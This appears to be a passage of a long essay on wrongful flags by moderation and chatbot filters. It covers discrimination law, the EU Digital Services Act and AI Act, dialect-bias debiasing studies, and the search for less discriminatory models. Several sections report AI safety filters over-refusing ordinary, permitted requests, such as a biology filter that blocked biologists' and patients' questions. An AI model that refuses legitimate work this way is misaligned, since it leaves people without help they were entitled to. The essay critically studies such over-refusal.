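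### A dialect filter under the same reasoning

Suppose a social network's filter removes 3 percent of harmless posts by members of an ethnic minority, many of whom write in a distinctive dialect, and 1 percent of everyone else's. The filter's threshold is a neutral criterion because the network applies it to everyone. The minority's higher rate of wrongful removals could count as a particular disadvantage, and no four-fifths rule prevents that finding. The network might argue that a court should compare the minority only with groups that post as much abuse. After *CHEZ*, the network has to prove that argument as part of its justification.

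The burden of proof also helps users who can't see how a filter works. They could submit matching posts in two dialects and show that the filter removes only one version. The Court said in *CHEZ* that a company's refusal to disclose information must not undermine the law's purpose. In *Danfoss* (1989), it ruled that once women showed they earned less than men on average, an employer with an opaque pay system had to prove it wasn't discriminating. A judge might treat an undisclosed filter the same way.

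The hardest part of a claim may be showing that the filter disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender trying to prevent money laundering required extra identification from a Danish citizen because he was born in Bosnia. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, partly because a country of birth doesn't correspond to one ethnic origin. A filter that works badly in Arabic might survive a challenge for the same reason, since people of many ethnic origins speak Arabic. A filter that penalizes Romani would be easier to challenge, because most of its speakers are Roma.

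The network could easily show that removing abuse is a legitimate aim. It would be harder to show that the current filter is necessary if retraining it on more dialect examples would reduce the gap without letting more abuse through. Meta would have a similar problem defending its old ban on using "shaheed" for people it had designated as dangerous, because it later adopted a narrower rule.

In the final weighing, the network would be in a better position than CHEZ. The network leaves up 97 percent of the minority's harmless posts and lets users appeal, whereas CHEZ raised every meter in the district. A blocklist that removes every post with a particular word is closer to what CHEZ did. A court would probably also tolerate more wrongful flags from a filter that prevents weapons attacks than from one that removes insults.

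### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

An operator can justify indirect discrimination, but almost never direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly even if nobody intended it to, because EU law, unlike US law, doesn't require intent. In their view, a claimant has to prove what they call proxy capacity, meaning that a feature is inextricably linked to a protected trait, and proxy use, meaning that the feature significantly influenced the decision and made it worse for the claimant.

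The standard example is refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant, which is direct sex discrimination even though many women aren't pregnant. Predictive accuracy is no defense. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, although sex helps predict claims.

Courts disagree about how close the link between a feature and a protected trait has to be for direct discrimination. UK judges require that everyone the feature disadvantages has the trait. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay while a woman of the same age got in free. This was direct discrimination because everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man, even though men of 65 and over also got in free.

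The EU's test for direct discrimination is looser than the UK's. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice said that a workplace ban on all visible signs of belief wasn't direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous ones could be, because some religions require head coverings. Under the UK test, the second ban wouldn't be direct discrimination, because it would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

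A filter that penalizes African American English (AAE), or a British dialect associated with one ethnic group, would probably not meet the UK test because some people outside the group write that way too. In the EU the result is less certain. Weerts and colleagues think courts in effect ask whether the person would have had the feature "but for" the protected trait. A Roma user could plausibly say that she wouldn't write in Romani but for her ethnic origin. The argument is weaker for a city dialect that young people of every background pick up from their friends.

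As Sharma warned, an average can hide a close link. In US census data on 48,842 people that Weerts and colleagues examined, sex and relationship to the head of the household had a mutual information of only 0.271 out of a possible 1. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were men.

A model can also combine features that are harmless separately. Attending a certain school may not reveal a person's sex, but it does if they graduated before the school admitted girls. Searching thousands of combinations for such links will turn up some that exist only by chance.

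Proving that a filter used the link is harder for text than for a form with separate fields, because subtle features of writing style are hard to isolate. Swapping a single identity word is much easier, but the claimant still needs access to the model, and the operator can argue that the word isn't inextricably linked to the trait. Weerts and colleagues say their tests can find warning signs, but caution that passing them doesn't clear a model.

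### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act can help a wrongly flagged user even when no protected trait is involved. Its main duties depend on the service's type and size.

| Duty | Services it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Regard for fundamental rights | All intermediary services, including hosts and platforms | Fair and proportionate enforcement of the service's own rules |
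| Reasons | Services that store users' content | An explanation of each restriction, including any use of automation and how to challenge it |
| Appeals | Online platforms, except small ones | At least six months to complain, and a decision that isn't solely automated |
| Error indicators | Intermediary services, except small ones | Public reports on the accuracy of automated moderation |
| Risk assessment | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | A yearly study of serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and measures to reduce them |

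The first duty partly fills the gaps in the EU's discrimination directives. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3*, services must act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to users' rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter forbids discrimination on many grounds, including language, religion, disability and sexual orientation. But a duty to have regard to a right is weaker than a ban on discrimination, and a platform could argue that it considered the right and still had good reason to remove a post.

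The rule on appeals requires qualified staff to supervise decisions. It doesn't require a person to check a post before the filter removes it, or specify how long a reviewer must spend on an appeal. A platform might comply even if its reviewers confirmed most of the filter's decisions within seconds.

The risk assessment is the duty best suited to finding a biased filter. Platforms must examine how their moderation systems affect risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to face discrimination. A platform could meet this duty properly by measuring false positive rates for minority languages and dialects. However, the act doesn't explicitly require those measurements, and the error indicators cover only official EU languages.

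Users can complain to a national regulator, and a platform that breaks the act is liable for the damage it causes them (Council of the European Union, 2022). They can also go to court. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against X for restricting the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher. He had shared criticism of an EU proposal to combat child sexual exploitation, and X's systems wrongly associated the post with such exploitation. The court found that X hadn't explained the restriction properly, and Mekić didn't have to prove that the filter treated any group worse than another.

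The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to consider users' freedom of expression when they adopt safety measures, and to handle complaints from people whose posts they have wrongly removed as illegal. Unlike EU law, it does not require services to give every affected user detailed reasons.

### Enforcement over wrongful removals

The main recent case about wrongful removals concerned Meta's appeals process. The European Commission gave its preliminary view in October 2025. Slaughter and May note that users apparently couldn't provide evidence or explain why they disagreed with a decision. A senior EU official said the case was partly about "moderation that has gone too far", according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

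Meta offered to change its process, and the European Commission made the offer legally binding on November 30, 2026, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users who appeal the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box to explain their case and can attach up to three files. Meta has four months to make the changes.

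The text box could help someone whose dialect a filter has misread by letting them explain what a phrase means. It will help less if the reviewer doesn't know the dialect, or if software judges the explanation. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to say who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play. Her group documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, according to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case didn't mean Meta was complying with all the relevant rules. The Commission has no other open proceedings on Meta's content moderation or appeals.

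Other cases push platforms to remove more content. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating whether X lets people appeal when it refuses to remove a post they reported. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026) says Meta did too little to detect scam advertisements. Meta could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, whereas the earlier appeals case ended without a fine. If this pattern continues, platforms will have more reason to fear missing a scam than removing an honest advertisement.

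### Chatbots and the AI Act

Most of the Digital Services Act's protections don't fit a chatbot's own filter. The duties to give reasons and hear appeals concern content that a service stores for its users, such as posts, whereas a chatbot that refuses a question is declining to write something itself. If the chatbot searches the web, its company may have to follow the rules for search engines. A very large search engine has to assess risks to fundamental rights, but it doesn't have to give users reasons for each refused question. A chatbot built into a large social network can also be covered by that network's risk assessment.

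Discrimination law has no such gap, because it covers services in general. A user whose ethnic group gets more wrongful refusals could bring an indirect discrimination claim against a chatbot company. EU data protection law may also help, because it restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Software suspending an account that someone needs for work might qualify if no human was involved, but refusing a single question probably wouldn't.

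The EU's AI Act adds little for ordinary users because its list of high-risk uses doesn't include content moderation or chatbot filters. The workplace filter from the earlier example could count as high-risk, since the list includes systems that monitor employees' behavior or influence promotions. If it does, the developer would have to examine the training data for bias. The developer could use sensitive data such as ethnicity to correct that bias, but only if nothing else worked and strict safeguards were in place. The employer would have to assign someone to oversee the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

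The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This mainly encourages stronger filters, because regulators worry most about risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. The act's definition of systemic risk also covers large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so a regulator could argue that a developer should check whether its filters refuse some groups more often. The act doesn't require developers to publish their filters' false positive rates.

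## Reducing wrongful flags and deciding who answers for them

Operators can reduce wrongful flags at every stage of a filter, from labeling the training data to handling appeals after a removal. Some remedies had almost no downside in tests, so operators that haven't tried them have less excuse for the remaining errors.

### Correcting the labels

Kim and colleagues closed the gap between dialects by adding a few dozen dialect prompts to the training data, but extra examples help only if their labels are right. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, worked with labels that were often wrong. They took 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two collections that Sap's team had examined and tried three kinds of remedy for bias against African American English (AAE):

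- Debiased training adds a second model that sees only an estimate of each tweet's dialect. This model accounts for whatever dialect predicts, so the main model has less reason to learn it. The team discards the second model afterward.
- Data filtering drops most of the training tweets. The best version kept the third that a classifier found hardest to learn, because easy examples may teach shortcuts.
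- Relabeling changes the labels themselves. GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrote AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the new version of a "toxic" tweet harmless, the team relabeled the original as harmless.

The table compares the results. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision and the true positive rate.

| Remedy | False positive rate for AAE | Flag rate for Black authors, relative to white authors | F1 |
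|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 1.74 times | 92.3 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 1.67 times | 92.3 |
| Data filtering | 13.7% | 1.84 times | 92.6 |
| Relabeling | 12.7% | 1.53 times | 91.6 |

Relabeling changed only 954 labels but removed about a quarter of the wrongful flags on AAE. F1 dropped slightly, but this may not be a real loss, because the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. Data filtering did nearly as well on AAE tweets but slightly widened the gap between Black and white authors, which a developer who measured only dialect would have missed.

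Debiased training reduced wrongful flags more for swear words, but it also lowered accuracy more. The false positive rate for harmless tweets with swear words fell from 65 to 44 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 94 to 90 percent. For slurs and similar identity terms, most methods left the false positive rate at about 86 percent. The published rates suggest that the test contained only 14 harmless tweets with these terms, so the result is weak evidence about reclaimed slurs in general.

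A company relabeling its data today would probably use a newer language model, which could reintroduce the bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 20 messages, each in both African American English (AAE) and Standard English. Eighteen models called the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The test was small and its messages were constructed, but the result held for nearly all the models, which came from nine organizations.

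Zhou and colleagues partly avoided this problem because their classifier judged the rewritten tweet instead of the AAE original, but their method depends on a faithful translation. When three of the researchers checked 50 relabeled tweets, they agreed with 84 percent of the changes on average. The team warned against using the method in a real filter, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and recommended hiring AAE speakers to label the text.

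### Testing with pairs

Paired tests help a developer find out what needs repair in a filter. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four recent language models to identify hate speech in a public test set that includes 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group named, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

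Most of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 wrongful flags on statements about Black people. The paired comparison leaves them out because the test set has no equivalent sentences for some other groups. Reclaimed speech therefore needs a separate test. A developer who ran only the pairs might conclude that the filter was nearly fair, although it would still wrongly flag Black users who reclaim slurs.

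The pairs also showed that another model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points. It often described a statement about women as personal dislike, but treated the same wording about transgender people as an attack on a group. Wang and Song then added to the prompt a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women hardly changed. The definition didn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 began to miss more attacks on immigrants. Anyone who tries to fix a filter by rewriting its instructions should therefore test it on the pairs again.

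A pair also has to vary the right feature. In Törnberg's experiments, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable, on average, than people with white names and the same biography. But all 19 rated people who wrote in AAE as less hireable. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias auditors most often look for. An audit that changed only names would have missed the penalty for dialect.

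### Separate thresholds for different groups

A deployer that can't retrain its filter could set a higher threshold for the group that gets more wrongful flags. This takes little work, but it can expose the same group to more abuse. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) warn that making a filter less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for its speakers.

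Raising the flagging threshold for African American English (AAE) would weaken protection more with some filters than with others. NSFW-T flagged more harmful prompts and more harmless prompts in AAE than in Standard English, so a higher threshold for AAE could narrow both gaps. OpenAI's moderation service already missed slightly more harmful prompts in AAE than in Standard English, and a higher threshold would widen that gap.

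In the United States, a threshold based on a user's race would probably count as disparate treatment in jobs, housing and credit, even if the operator meant well. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of loan pricing, found that including race and gender in the risk models could correct their errors but would violate fair lending laws. Those laws don't cover social networks, but Section 1981 might, because the operator would be using race on purpose.

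A threshold based on the dialect of a message would be easier to defend, since it would apply to anyone who wrote that way. But a challenger could argue that the operator chose dialect as a stand-in for race, the kind of purpose that mattered in *Feeney*. Dialect detectors also make many mistakes, and abusive users could add a few dialect words to get the more lenient threshold. Retraining on more dialect examples avoids these problems because the same threshold still applies to every message.

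### Information about speaker and audience

Better training can't settle cases where the right answer depends on who is speaking. When Dorn and colleagues told language models that a text's author belonged to the group a slur targets and added worked examples, precision rose but the models missed more harmful texts. Llama 2 flagged 78 percent of harmful texts by group members, down from 90 percent, and Mistral, another open model, flagged 28 percent, down from 65 percent.

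A platform seldom knows whether an author belongs to the group, so it would have to ask or guess. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tested guessing on about 2,000 Italian and Spanish tweets with LGBTQ+ terms. They had a language model guess, from each tweet and its author's profile, whether the author belonged to or supported the LGBTQ+ community. They then trained a model on those guesses and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs.

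This brought no significant gain. The average F1 score was slightly lower, at 0.88 instead of 0.90 in Italian and 0.64 instead of 0.67 in Spanish. The result suggests that a platform gains little by turning a user's profile into an explicit guess about their sexuality. It doesn't mean that context is useless, because the ordinary classifier could already read the profile. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that such guesses risk violating privacy and stereotyping people, and used them only for training.

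Some useful context doesn't involve anyone's identity. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about a chat. Such a message is a warning sign from an unknown adult but may be innocent from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A platform could check whether the two users already know each other and look at their earlier messages. The researchers, two of whom work for the safety company Tuteliq, think filters should recognize acts such as demanding secrecy or payment, because these are more alike across languages than the words people use. They haven't tested such a filter.

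### Reasons and human review

Users can appeal more effectively if they know why a filter flagged their content, and EU law already requires platforms to explain this in many cases. Language models can produce an explanation for every decision, and Wang and Song used such explanations to discover that Hy4 applied a different standard to women. But an explanation may not give the real reason for a decision. Törnberg notes that models' justifications for their labels rarely mention these biases. Operators should therefore use explanations to help users contest decisions, and test the filter separately.

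Human review before a penalty can prevent harm that an appeal would only repair later, but someone has to pay for the reviewers' time. In the earlier example of a million messages, the filter raised 12,938 flags. Checking them all at one minute each would take about 216 hours.

Operators can save money by sending reviewers only the cases where the model reports low confidence. Wang and Song found that GLM's confidence was a good guide to its mistakes, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash reported at least 90 percent confidence in 84 percent of its errors. Reviewers who saw only decisions below that level would catch at most 16 percent of MiniMax's errors, so they should also see a random sample of confident flags.

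Reviewers can make the same mistakes as the original labelers, so they should know the dialect or at least be told which one they are probably reading.

### Why equally accurate filters can treat groups differently

A filter's accuracy does not depend on whom its mistakes affect. Suppose three filters catch the same harmful posts, and each also receives 10,000 harmless posts, 1,000 of them in a dialect.

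| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags, dialect | 110 | 20 | 10 |
| Wrongful flags, Standard English | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| All wrongful flags | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| False positive rate, dialect | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| False positive rate, Standard English | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Filters A and B are equally accurate, but only A has a gap between groups. Computer scientists use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many equally accurate models. Developers make many choices that accuracy alone doesn't settle, such as which features to include, and each can change whom the errors affect. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) examines model multiplicity in toxicity filters, where even the random seed, a number that sets the starting point of training, can have this effect.

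Replacing filter A with either B or C would help dialect speakers, but B would double the rate of wrongful flags for everyone else, while C would make nobody worse off. Judging by Kim and colleagues' retrained classifiers, a filter like C may be available when the original training data contained little dialect.

### The case for a duty to search

A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that companies should have to look for alternatives before they deploy a model in employment, housing or credit. Under the usual three-step test, the person suing has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, but rarely has the data, the money or the model to do so. The developer already builds and compares many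 versions.

Black and colleagues' legal argument concerns the second step, where the company must show that its practice is necessary. They say a model can't be necessary if a reasonable search would have found one that works equally well with less disparity. Some courts took a similar view in the 1970s, and the 1978 Uniform Guidelines made a search for alternatives part of an employer's justification. Under Title VII, however, alternatives belong to a separate third step. Federal agencies have also turned against the whole doctrine, so the proposal has less official support than when it was made.

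To meet the duty, a company would need ways to obtain or estimate demographic data, measure disparities before and after launch, search for alternatives, and decide when to adopt one. A filter developer can begin with less sensitive data by comparing the filter's results on harmless texts in several dialects, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race. A court would still want to know how the filter affected actual groups of people.

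Black and colleagues' main example is Upstart, the lending company where Sharma works. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, which approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. The monitor tried different combinations of the model's inputs and settings, and found several versions with smaller disparities whose performance was within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's score. Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the loss of accuracy was unacceptable. The process took most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. The case shows that a search can find models with smaller disparities, and that the main dispute can be over whether they are equally accurate.

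Black and colleagues also answer the objection that the search is itself racial discrimination. They read the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against affirmative action in college admissions as concerning decisions about individuals. A developer who compares the racial effects of two models, then applies one to everybody, makes no decision about a person because of race. The Office of Legal Counsel's objection to measures meant to change a racial balance would be easier to answer for filter C, which reduces errors overall, than for filter B.

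### The limits of the search

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a more systematic search method, which looks for the smallest disparity while keeping error rates within fixed limits. The method could help the person suing as well as the lender. In their summary, *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, they say it is unsettled how much performance, if any, a company should give up.

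In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas point out that this method works for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than the language models behind many current filters. They then examine several objections a company might raise.

Someone can nearly always build a model that looks better on past data. Such a model could memorize the correct answer for every old case and still fail on new ones. Laufer and colleagues therefore say that a court should ask how an alternative model would perform on future cases, which requires judgment as well as measurement.

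Laufer and colleagues prove that accuracy conflicts with equal flag rates only above a certain level of performance, which few real models reach. This weakens another argument a company might make, that accuracy makes disparity unavoidable because a perfect filter would more often flag a group that posts more abuse. The argument is even weaker for wrongful flags, because a perfect filter would have a false positive rate of zero in every group.

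Another objection is that searching for a less discriminatory model takes too much computation. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but that a company with full information about the population could efficiently find one almost as good. In one experiment, they trained random forests, a common type of model, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They compared up to 100 versions and chose the one with the smallest gap between groups. On new data, the gap shrank by about 1 percentage point and performance improved slightly. A search on a smaller set of credit data did not significantly reduce the gap.

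The chosen random forest had the smallest gap on new data only 37 percent of the time. A company can therefore search honestly and still reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing companies just for that.

Lenders already search for fairer models with little official guidance. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few people in the industry described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1 or 2 percent. The report drew on 35 interviews, and Upturn's summary of it says that search methods vary widely and that most other industries lack even the basic checks common in lending. A filter developer could use the lenders' method by adding the false positive rate for each dialect to the figures it already uses to choose a model.

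### Who controls what

Responsibility for a wrongful flag should depend on what each party could have changed and what it could have known.

| | Controls | Could foresee | Often can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | The label on each text | That some texts are ambiguous | The author, the audience and how a filter will use the label |
| Vendor | Labeling instructions, training data, choice of model | Errors on dialects and identity words | The customer's users, threshold and penalties |
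| Deployer | Threshold, penalty, appeals | The flags its settings will produce on its own traffic | Training data and the models the vendor rejected |

An online worker who labels a tweet without context has the least control, so whoever chose the workers and wrote their instructions bears most of the responsibility for a bad label. This is even clearer when the labeler is a language model, because the vendor can test it on paired messages before using it, and Törnberg's results are a good reason to do so.

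The vendor has the most control over what the classifier learns. Researchers reported errors on identity words in 2017 and on AAE in 2019, so vendors should now expect such errors. A vendor may not be able to predict which dialects its classifier will have problems with, since NSFW-T had a problem with Chicano English but not with Jamaican English. But it can test several dialects and publish the results with a recommended threshold.

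The deployer decides what happens to someone when the filter makes an error. It can delete a flagged post, reduce its reach or ask a person to check it, and it can set a lower threshold than the vendor recommends. It is also best placed to test the filter on its own users' text, which matters because error rates vary so much between kinds of text. Even a small forum that can't retrain a vendor's model can refuse to suspend people automatically based on an untested score.

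Companies such as Meta and Anthropic write the rules for their filters and develop and deploy the filters themselves, so they can't blame an outside vendor for wrongful flags. When a filter correctly applies a rule that is too broad, as with Meta's old ban on "shaheed", the people who wrote and approved the rule are responsible.

Launching a model changes what a company can foresee. Laufer and colleagues describe a firm that chooses between two models that look equally fair, then learns from real use that the other would have been fairer. It would be harsh to blame the firm for its original choice, but keeping the less fair model after learning this is a new decision. A company also shouldn't benefit from avoiding such information. Black and colleagues would presume that a company without a process for measuring disparities had failed in its duty to search.

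### Testing the defenses

Operators sometimes reply that errors aren't discrimination. The judge in *Newman* reasoned similarly, saying that a promise of equal treatment didn't guarantee a perfect algorithm. This reply is a good one if the errors fall at random, or if the company is accused of meaning to harm a group. It doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact or indirect discrimination, which requires no intent. It also becomes less persuasive with time, because an operator that keeps a filter like A after somebody has shown it filter C is choosing to keep the extra errors.

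Another defense is that missed harm is worse than a wrongful flag. That can justify a low threshold, especially for weapons, but only if the extra flags catch more harm. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open filters in eleven languages. In 51 of 55 combinations, the filter was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from similar harmless ones. One filter made both the most wrongful flags and the most misses in the same language, so speakers of that language had less freedom and less safety.

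An operator that relies on this defense should therefore publish both the false positive and false negative rates for each group. Sabadin and colleagues found that a filter can seem fairest to the language it processes worst if only false positives are counted. A filter that recognizes little in a language may flag very little of it.

Moderation often protects the same minorities who complain about it, as operators can also argue, and a platform that stopped filtering slurs would expose their targets to more abuse. But removing a harmless joke between friends protects neither of them. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which a toxicity service scored the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists, though much of the drag queens' mock rudeness was a way to cope with hostility. The operator's defense has to be true of the particular filter, which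 the operator can check by comparing how much abuse against a group the filter stops with how much harmless speech by that group's members it removes.

### People whom discrimination law leaves out

Biologists and programmers can't use most of these legal arguments, but the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that discrimination law should be extended to some people in their position. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), she concludes that existing European doctrine doesn't cover "algorithmic groups", which software creates by sorting people according to shared features.

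People can't change their ethnic origin, which is one reason often given for protecting it. Wachter argues that software can make other features just as hard to change in practice, and gives five sources of this "artificial immutability": opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntariness and invisibility, and the lack of a social concept. People can't avoid a feature if they don't know that it counts against them, if its meaning keeps shifting, or if the group it puts them in has no name.

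The theory fits the HERMES.md case surprisingly well, because the trigger was hidden and people with that file name in a recent commit message didn't see themselves as a group. It fits the case of biologists using Claude Fable 5 less well, because biology is a familiar category and Anthropic was open about the restriction. Biologists couldn't avoid the filter without avoiding their work, but that resulted from their occupation and Anthropic's rule and had little to do with hidden sorting. They arguably suffered the greater loss, so the theory may base protection on how obscure a rule is instead of how much harm it does.

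A broader objection is that every classifier sorts people into groups, and if discrimination law protected all of them, almost any automated decision would need a legal justification. Hellman's view that the law is concerned with demeaning treatment is another reason to keep it narrower. Sending a virologist's question to an older model is inconvenient, but it doesn't express contempt for virologists. Courts would also struggle to define or compare groups that change whenever a developer retrains a model.

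Wrongly flagged people's claims are better based on how the operator treats each person, whatever group they belong to. They can reasonably ask for notice that a filter has acted, a chance to correct its decision, and a penalty no heavier than the evidence supports.

Anthropic's biology filter shows how such claims can differ. A patient asking about a cholesterol test could fairly expect Anthropic to narrow the filter as soon as it could, which took about two months. A virologist whose question could help a weapons program has a weaker claim to an answer, but a good claim to know which rule applied and to have a workable way to get verified access. Anthropic owed sasha-id a refund from the start, regardless of publicity.
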